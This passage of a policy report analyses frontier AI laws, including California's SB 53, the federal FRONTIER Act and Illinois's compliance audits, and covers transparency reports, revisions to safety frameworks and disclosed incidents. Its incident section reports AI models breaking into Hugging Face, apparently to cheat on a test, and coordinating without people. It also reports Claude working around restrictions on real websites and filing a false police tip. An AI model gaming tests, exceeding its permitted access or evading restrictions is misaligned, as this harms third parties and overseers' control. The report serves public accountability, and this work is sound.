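The signatories' two examples of bias were a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it disadvantaged women and an algorithm for managing patients' health care. Their sources date from 2018 and 2019. Even GPT-3, from 2020, used less than a hundredth of the compute that now defines a frontier model, so a frontier AI law would not have covered either system, however broadly it defined harm. Adding bias to SB 53 would do little about specialized hiring software, most of which comes from companies the law does not cover.

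Little evidence suggests that laws on catastrophic risk crowd out other laws. California has laws on training data and on marking AI-generated content as well as SB 53. But legislatures have limited attention, and one that has just passed an "AI safety" law may feel less pressure to pass another. The name can also mislead voters who assume the law covers the harms they have read about.

### Measuring rare disasters

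Ordinary harms are usually easier to measure than catastrophic ones. To test a bank's loan approval model for racial bias, an auditor could submit 10,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's race and compare the approval rates. The auditor could repeat the test after the bank changed the model to see whether the gap had closed.

Nobody can reliably estimate the expected deaths from a biological attack aided by an AI model. Suppose one expert estimates a one in 10,000 chance each year that a model will help someone kill 100,000 people, which is an expected toll of ten deaths a year. Another expert puts the chance at one in a million, which lowers the expected toll to 0.1 deaths a year. No existing test can determine which of them is right, and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act specifies whether either risk is "material". A developer can measure whether its model helps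 novices in a simulated laboratory exercise, but estimating the probability of an attack from that result takes a great deal of guesswork.

The difficulty of estimating catastrophic risk weakens any law that relies on developers' own estimates. But it does not make the danger smaller, and it would be strange to regulate only the harms that are easy to count. A better response is to collect more evidence about near misses, which is another reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident.

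### The dispute over state laws

A narrow federal law does little harm to people who want a wider one, as long as states can still pass wider laws themselves. But the Great American AI Act draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's safety duties for developers concerned catastrophic risk, but its restriction on state laws was not limited in that way. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarking, neither of which is about catastrophes.

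In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union rejected the draft with a "Hard no", citing harm that AI was already causing in workplaces, schools and hospitals. Some critics supported the draft's approach to safety but still opposed it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, yet "net-negative as written" because of its effect on state laws.

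The sponsors had tried to limit that effect. States could still have regulated how companies use and deploy AI, and enforced laws that apply to everyone. The Demand Progress letter replied that the distinction between use and development "falls apart", because a developer controls a model's behavior mainly through training. Almost any rule about what a model may do could then count as a rule about its development.

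Their example of racist lending is weak, since discrimination law applies to everyone and the draft would not have affected it. AB 1064, a California bill to block AI systems that pose certain risks to children, is a better example. Its critics had already complained that it would force companies to change how they trained and evaluated their models. The Future of Privacy Forum thought a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one requiring changes to a model's training or testing was harder to classify. That uncertainty could have deterred states even if they were likely to win in court. As the signatories pointed out, a state attorney general with a small budget might not start a case that could take years.

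The FRONTIER Act narrowed the restriction on states to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state laws that protect children from AI, rules on how businesses use AI, and laws that do not single out AI developers. These changes won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office. The press release presents the change in a flattering light. The bill covered no wider a range of harms than the draft, so Public Knowledge's main objection must have been to the loss of state laws. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, welcomed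 some of the changes but still objected to the restriction on states.

The July text still blocks more than it replaces. Its section on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they could be catastrophic. A state that required chatbot developers to report suicides among adult users might therefore lose that law, with no federal requirement to replace it. The restriction also protects AI developers that have no duties under the bill. If a company kept all its models below 10^26 operations, the federal law would not require it to report the theft of a model's weights, and no state could write a rule requiring AI developers to do so.

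*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals in Congress as of December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of them would override stronger state laws. If that remains true, a federal law limited to catastrophic risk would no longer stop states from going further.

### Wider alternatives

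HB 1709, the Texas bill on AI in decisions about jobs and services, focused on ordinary harms. It would have required an impact assessment for the bank's lending model, the example that SB 53 most clearly leaves out. But it would not have covered the model that deceived its developer, which had not yet made a decision about anyone. Nor would it have addressed the cyberattack, because criminals would not comply with the assessment requirement. It probably would not have covered the chatbot either, because a conversation does not usually determine whether someone gets a job or a service. SB 53 and HB 1709 therefore deal with almost entirely different harms. A state could pass both, although a bill like HB 1709 would still need a way to avoid burdening thousands of ordinary businesses.

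Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This could cover the $900 million cyberattack if the agent had acted on its own.

A law could also still focus on the largest developers but address more of the harm they cause. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose audits of four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. The first three overlap with the dangers in SB 53 but don't use its casualty and damage thresholds. The fourth would cover the chatbot deaths.

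There is a good practical reason to include that fourth category. The developer has the records of millions of conversations and may be the only one able to spot a pattern, since a parent or a coroner sees only one death. With biased lending, by contrast, the bank has its own records and a regulator can ask for them. However, auditors would need a wider range of skills, because someone who can test a model's knowledge of viruses may know very little about teenagers in distress.

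## Transparency reports and what they have shown so far

Developers hold most of the information about what their models can do and what has gone wrong with them. SB 53 requires them to disclose some of it in four forms: a safety framework, a transparency report for each new model, confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally, and reports of critical safety incidents. The public can read only the frameworks and the transparency reports.

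### What SB 53 requires developers to disclose

The table follows the text of the act in AGORA's archive.

| Disclosure | Who must provide it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | At all times, with a review at least once a year and 30 days to publish a material change |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
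| Risk summaries in the transparency report | Large frontier developers | The public | By the same release |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Critical safety incident reports | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery, or sooner in an emergency |

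The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. The act requires the developer to describe its approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard for that approach. A developer that rarely used outside evaluators, and explained this in its framework, would arguably comply.

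The basic transparency report has little to do with safety. It lists the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the company. A smaller frontier developer could fit this on one page. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put everything in a system card, the technical document that many labs already publish with a new model.

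A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a frontier model available to others. A model that employees use internally for months does not need one, and lending a model to outsiders for testing does not count as a release. The state learns about these models mainly through the confidential summaries. But a developer only has to summarize "any assessment" of the risk, so one that had not made an assessment would have nothing to send. It might then have trouble showing that it had followed its framework, since the framework must describe how it assesses these risks.

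The summaries of internal use and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The act requires no similar report on the summaries. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organizations, objects that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly keep information from the public. Some secrecy makes sense, because an incident report may describe an unfixed weakness. There seems to be less reason to withhold even the number of summaries the state has received.

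### Redaction

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. For example, a developer that tested whether its model helps novices grow a virus could remove the laboratory steps and still publish the success rates. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years, so the Attorney General could ask for it in a later lawsuit. Nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction beforehand.

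Large developers may rarely need to redact their transparency reports, because they only have to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A developer that leaves an awkward test result out of a summary has not redacted anything, so it does not have to explain the omission. The main limit on such omissions is the act's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an outsider who has not seen the full assessment would struggle to notice that a summary was misleading.

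### How disclosure could improve safety

Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published plan. If a company promises in its framework to apply a safeguard to any model with strong hacking abilities, and the system card for such a model omits the safeguard, a researcher can point this out within days of release. The company then has to explain itself to reporters, customers and perhaps the Attorney General.

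Publication also lets people compare companies. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a post on LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came with a 212-page system card, while OpenAI published far less text and far fewer benchmark results. Length is a poor measure of quality, but a customer who cares about safety could at least ask OpenAI why it had published less. Comparing results is harder. SB 53's findings call for "standardized" reporting, but the act prescribes no common test or format. If one company's model scores 40% on its own biology test and another's scores 60% on a different one, a reader cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

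Employees can use a written promise too. An engineer who thinks a release is premature can cite the company's own framework, which should carry more weight than a personal opinion. SB 53 also protects some employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

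These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A salesperson who saw an alarming message about a model would probably not qualify. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but they may have less protection if they report a danger that breaks no law. However, the whistleblower section covers more models than the rest of the act. It applies to dangers from any foundation model a frontier developer makes, so a safety researcher at Anthropic could report a danger from a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

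Penalties also give large developers a reason to keep their promises and describe their compliance truthfully. Each fine is capped at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit may matter more than the fine.

However, the penalties could make frameworks vaguer. The act punishes companies for breaking their promises but lets them decide what to promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise against precise commitments. For example, the Attorney General could more easily prove that a developer broke a promise to stop training if a model scores above 60% on a named test than a promise to consider appropriate measures.

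*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a related problem with laws that require developers to disclose training data. A developer may rationally prefer the penalty for not disclosing to the copyright or privacy liability it could face if it disclosed honestly. A company that found a serious danger in its model might similarly worry that publishing the finding would give evidence to people who later sue it.

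### Scores for company disclosures in 2025

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall comes from a harder test and a different group of companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added indicators on subjects such as data acquisition, made several older ones more demanding, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek.

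For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports about their own models, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that fills in its own report can supply details that an outsider would not find. The index also covers subjects that SB 53 does not, such as training data, and companies far from the frontier, such as the image-generation company Midjourney. Its average is therefore weak evidence of how well the largest developers report catastrophic risk.

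In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, concede that low scores may be natural in a young field. They scored what companies wrote down, which may differ from what the companies do. But they calculated that a company could reach 54% by adopting, for each criterion, the best practice already adopted by any of the twelve, so impossible standards can't fully explain the low scores.

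Every company in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. In many frameworks, companies committed only to measures they "may consider" or would take "as appropriate", even for decisions as important as pausing development.

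Stelling and her colleagues concluded that the frameworks worked better for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold the companies accountable. SB 53 gives these documents legal force but does not require the missing detail. A framework could score very badly on the 65 criteria and still cover all ten of the act's subjects.

### Changes to safety frameworks

A promise is also less useful if the company can quietly change it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how strongly it bound the company. Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a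 blog post.

For eight of the twelve revisions, the company had published such an account. These eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and the accounts did not clearly identify 64% of them. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment that changed, without stating how, counts as identifying the change. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

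Companies were also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict standard, companies failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones in their accounts. By the looser standard, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention weakened commitments about as often as strengthened ones, but in vaguer terms.

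The broad pattern in Zhu's results is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, which depend on many judgments about what counts as material or announced. Claude models made the first pass through the commitments and did most of the checking, and no other person coded them independently. This is slightly awkward because Anthropic, which makes Claude, was one of the companies in the study. Two other Claude models coded a sample and got similar overall results, but their agreement with Zhu on whether companies had announced a change was fairly low.

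The study also includes the old and new wording of many commitments. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the three leading developers have all changed their commitments, and comparing the two versions confirms this. The table gives one example for each company, all from before the group made this argument in November 2025.

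| Company and date of revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Did the company announce the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause scaling or delay releases if safety procedures fall behind | Act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until the required safeguards are ready | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to enable outside research and government access for model releases | Evaluation by third parties at OpenAI's discretion | No |
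| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A risk threshold of AI progress speeding up substantially, with doubling from 2020–2024 rates as an example | The same threshold, measured against "historical rates" and with no example | Partly; it said it had "sharpened" its definitions |

After the 2024 revision, Anthropic still promised to pause training in some circumstances. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and now commits to delaying development as needed only if it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic explained this decision at length, but Zhu found that the explanation left out many smaller changes in the same revision.

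Competition also affects the other two frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. These provisions have some logic, since one company's restraint achieves less if others go ahead anyway. But if every company relaxes its safeguards in response to the others, all of them can end up with weaker protection without breaking a promise.

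Some changes are improvements. Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. Some early promises may have been impractical, and a law that made them permanent would discourage companies from making any. The stronger criticism is that readers often can't tell what changed.

SB 53 should help with this, since a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But companies' accounts failed to identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the act took effect and 67% in the five since. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but Zhu points out that the act requires the wrong thing, because a company can justify a revision without listing what changed. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and whether it strengthens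 or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide much of this information, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions.

xAI is the most obvious candidate for enforcement in Zhu's data. Zhu found no explanation for any of the four revisions to xAI's framework, including one from June 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. That revision weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments. Although Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the act, it may have done so if it counts as a large frontier developer and published no justification elsewhere.

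Two other features of the act make changes harder to follow. A developer can change its framework on the day it releases a model and publish the new version up to 30 days later, so the public may meanwhile be reading a plan that no longer applies. The act also does not require companies to keep old versions online. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, parts of which closely follow SB 53's wording, and it has published a list of changes to that document since December 2025. But Zhu could not find the three earlier versions on the site that hosts it, so outsiders cannot easily check the list against them.

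### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI had classified the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that level. For such models, OpenAI's safety framework calls for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

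OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card. The company had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

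Both parts of the answer are open to challenge. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

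The act does not specify whether an ambiguous promise should be read in the developer's favor. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to false statements and does not mention a developer's failure to follow its framework. OpenAI might therefore have broken the law even if it sincerely believed its own reading. But if the framework never required the safeguards for this model, OpenAI did not violate it. A court would also have to find that GPT-5.3-Codex was a frontier model under the act, which depends on how much compute OpenAI used to train it. OpenAI's reply to Nolan did not rely on that point.

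The complaint shows both the value of disclosure and its limits. An outside group could make a detailed accusation within a week because OpenAI had published both its plan and its account of the model. But outsiders could not run OpenAI's tests or see the evidence behind its experts' judgment, so they could not resolve the factual question.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Later that month, The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that the office was adding in-house AI expertise and looking into xAI over sexualized images, an issue SB 53 does not cover. As of early December 2026, the Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case against any company under SB 53.

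### Incidents that companies chose to disclose

The most alarming information of 2026 came from voluntary disclosure by OpenAI rather than from SB 53. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI employees told a security conference in August that the models had also worked together through message boards without human involvement. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

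A company can voluntarily disclose a problem only after noticing it, and it chooses when to do so. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. They cited a Reuters report in which sources said that OpenAI did not notice the attack for about a week.

Other companies then came forward. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic found its own cases in a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One disclosure led to another, but the review's findings also suggest that nobody had been looking closely enough when the tests were run.

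In October, Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But the company took about two months to detect the tip and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

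Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an embarrassing report that SB 53 almost certainly did not require. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But the police had received false evidence about a murder, and the delay before they learned it was false could have mattered if a detective had taken the tip seriously. A stricter reporting deadline would not have prevented most of that delay. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly can report late without breaking the rule.

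OpenAI has proposed a partial fix. In August 2026 it asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal covers conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the attack on Hugging Face, but not a false tip on a public website, which requires no break-in and exposes no confidential information.

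The head of an AI control company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, because monitoring is expensive, but he also thought the protections might be necessary. California could avoid most of the problem by requiring only large frontier developers to do the monitoring.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", and that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is largely right. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and a careful reader can sometimes spot a conflict between the framework and a system card, but readers can't check whether the company ran a dangerous-capability test properly or left out a worrying result. Illinois will use audits to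 address some of these gaps.

Verification would not help if the company's standard were too low. Until June 2026, xAI's framework allowed the company to deploy a system whose dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. An auditor could have confirmed that a model met this standard even if it lied in 49% of the test's cases. Zhu found that xAI then replaced the number with a general promise to decide whether risks are acceptable, which is harder to fail or to check. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained to Nolan about "how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

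Supporters of the act reply that it is meant as a beginning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, says that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but that waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm. It argues that disclosure gives legislators evidence for better rules while companies, which have most of the expertise, work out how to manage the risks. Brookings similarly describes SB 53 as building the "information infrastructure" for future policy. Ziosi and her co-authors also want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and to make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

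The authors are not neutral, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the working group behind the California Report and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives SB 53's reports. But the public record partly supports their argument. Stelling and Zhu could identify specific weaknesses in company frameworks only because the documents were public, and a legislature could adopt the changes Zhu proposes. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins also led quickly to proposals for stronger rules.

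It is less clear that SB 53 deserves the credit. Most of the frameworks in both studies came out before the act took effect, and the companies disclosed the break-ins voluntarily. The act may have prompted some frameworks, since Anthropic and xAI both published new ones in the last two weeks of December 2025, just before their legal duties began.

The reply also depends on the disclosures being good enough to use. To set a binding limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon, legislators would need results from different companies on similar tests. SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests and publish only a summary, so several more years of reports might not provide comparable results. Requiring companies to run a few common tests and publish the results in the same format would make the evidence much more useful, even before anyone decided what a passing score should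 be.

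## Audits of whether a developer follows its own rules

A company that has promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons might skip a test when a launch is running late. Readers of its transparency report could easily miss the skipped test, because the company writes the report itself. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to let an outside auditor look at the underlying records.

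### What a compliance audit checks

A compliance auditor checks whether a developer obeyed the law and its own safety framework, working mainly from records such as test logs, contracts and approval memos. People also use the word "audit" for checks with other purposes. The table applies each kind of check to the danger that a model will help a novice grow a virus.

| Check | Question | Example |
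|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Did the developer do what the law and its framework require? | Look for dated results of the virus test that the framework promises |
| Capability evaluation | What can the model do? | Compare novices who use the model in a laboratory simulation with novices who don't |
| Red-teaming | Can a determined attacker get past the safeguards? | Have specialists pose as terrorists and try to extract instructions |
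| Certification | Does the product or company meet a standard that somebody else set? | Issue a certificate if the model scores below a published limit |
| Adequacy assessment | Are the safety measures good enough? | Judge whether the tests and safeguards make the danger acceptably small |

A compliance auditor may read the results of evaluations and red-teaming but does not have to repeat them. If a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will do red-teaming, the auditor checks that they did. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the Illinois audit "relatively modest" because it does not cover a model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. Certification would be harder to introduce, since experts have not agreed on a safety standard for frontier models.

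### The Illinois audit step by step

The Illinois General Assembly's text requires large frontier developers to hire auditors, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and would have to start hiring auditors that April.

The company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the state does not license auditors. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the fee depend on the result. The company can still hire a different firm the next year, which could make an auditor reluctant to upset it.

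The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which closely follows SB 53's rules on false statements, safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use. So the auditor has to check that the company published what it should have and that it followed its own framework.

The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, so the audit does not cover it. An auditor could find that a company had ignored the incident procedure in its own framework, but would not have to check whether the company reported the incident to the state within 72 hours. This gap is odd, because a missed deadline is one of the easiest failures to check. It may be a mistake, since another part of the act, on when federal rules can replace the state's, seems to be written as if the Illinois audit covers incident reporting.

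The company must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. The text does not mention staff interviews or direct access to the model, though an auditor could argue that some promises are impossible to check without them. To protect its secrets or public safety, the company may make auditors work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits make sense for a description of how to grow a virus, but an auditor would struggle to compare hundreds of ordinary test records under them.

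The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements where needed. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls (the procedures that make sure employees follow the rules) and whether the senior people in charge have enough power to do their jobs. The report also covers the auditor's staff, methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

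The Illinois text requires an auditor to judge whether a company's controls make employees apply a safeguard. The auditor does not have to judge whether the safeguard works unless the company's framework promises a particular level of performance. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, goes further than the text when it writes that AI audits involve verifying the "actual effectiveness" of a company's risk reduction.

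Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. But the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not specify what period it must cover. The duties to follow a framework and to be audited begin on the same day, so an audit in early 2028 might cover only a few weeks of compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before then.

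### What happens after a bad report

A bad audit report has no automatic consequences. The act does not define a failing result, and a company does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations or withdraw a model. The Attorney General can sue for a fine if a company violated its own framework or made a false statement, but nobody else can sue under the act.

The report should make such a lawsuit much easier to prepare. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practices. But the Attorney General gets only the redacted copy, even on request, and might need to open an investigation or go to court to see the rest. The legislature apparently expected the state to obtain some unredacted reports, because the act exempts any that the state holds from public records requests.

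A company that fails to have an audit done faces the same penalties. A developer that expected a terrible report could in theory avoid it by paying a fine of at most $1 million, although the refusal would attract attention and the maximum fine would triple the next time.

### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, as received by the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, shares much of its language with Illinois's requirement. It would apply to developers in both of the bill's tiers. Upper-tier developers would also need a licensed organization to assess whether their safety measures were adequate. Section 4(c)'s rules on competence and conflicts of interest are nearly identical to Illinois's, but several other parts differ.

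| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks compliance with | Framework, transparency reports, summaries for the state and truthfulness of public statements | Framework only |
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other information |
| Required content of the framework | Ten subjects | Nine subjects, plus minimum requirements set by federal regulation |
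| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

The federal auditor would have better access. An auditor will learn more about whether a safety officer can really block a release by talking to that officer than by reading an organization chart.

The federal penalties could also be much larger than those in Illinois. If a company broke a promise in its framework for 30 days, the federal maximum would be $30 million, while the Illinois maximum might be $1 million. The Justice Department could also ask a court to order the company to comply.

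The most important difference is probably that a company's framework would have to meet minimum requirements, so the company could not promise whatever it liked. An official in the Commerce Department would have to set these requirements within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The auditor would check only whether the company had followed its framework, and the government would have to check whether the framework met the minimum.

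The Illinois audit is broader in other ways. If an executive lied at a conference about how the company had tested a model, the lie would violate the Illinois act and fall within the audit. The FRONTIER Act's rule on false statements applies only to what a developer knowingly puts in a transparency report.

The bill is unclear about how much of the audit report the government would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a redacted copy, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. The second clause is more sensible, since an official can hardly judge whether a redaction was necessary without seeing what the developer removed.

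### How California and New York dropped their audits

SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers*, the auditors would have checked whether companies kept their safety promises and whether their safety measures were working. The second check would have gone beyond what Illinois now requires. The late start was meant to leave time for another bill to set auditing standards.

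*The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds) reported at the time that the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the audits from the bill shortly before it passed. A shortage of auditors seems unlikely to have been the main reason, because the bill already allowed more than four years to find some.

Industry pressure is a more likely explanation. The San Francisco Public Press reported that technology lobbyists had told Senator Wiener they disapproved of early versions. The outlet also asked for records of his contacts with the industry, but he did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release them. It is therefore still unknown who asked for this change.

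New York dropped its audit requirement earlier in the process. As introduced, the RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and send yearly reports to the state's attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The NYU Stern Center writes that New York "initially passed" an audit requirement and then removed it during months of negotiation. That timing seems wrong, because MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reported in June 2025, while the bill was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision, that the requirement had already been removed. The California Report, which recommended outside audits, came out that same week.

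The bill faced heavy lobbying. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York. But some of that money may have been spent after the audit requirement was dropped from the bill, so the spending is only weak evidence of why it was dropped.

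Illinois legislators faced similar opposition and kept the audits, but compromised on the details. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that they moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and clarified who could act as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect companies' secrets. The bill then passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5.

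### Two developers that both pass

An example shows the limit of a compliance audit. Alder and Birch are imaginary developers whose new models are equally good at biology. Both frameworks cover all ten subjects that Illinois requires, but Alder's promises are much stricter.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
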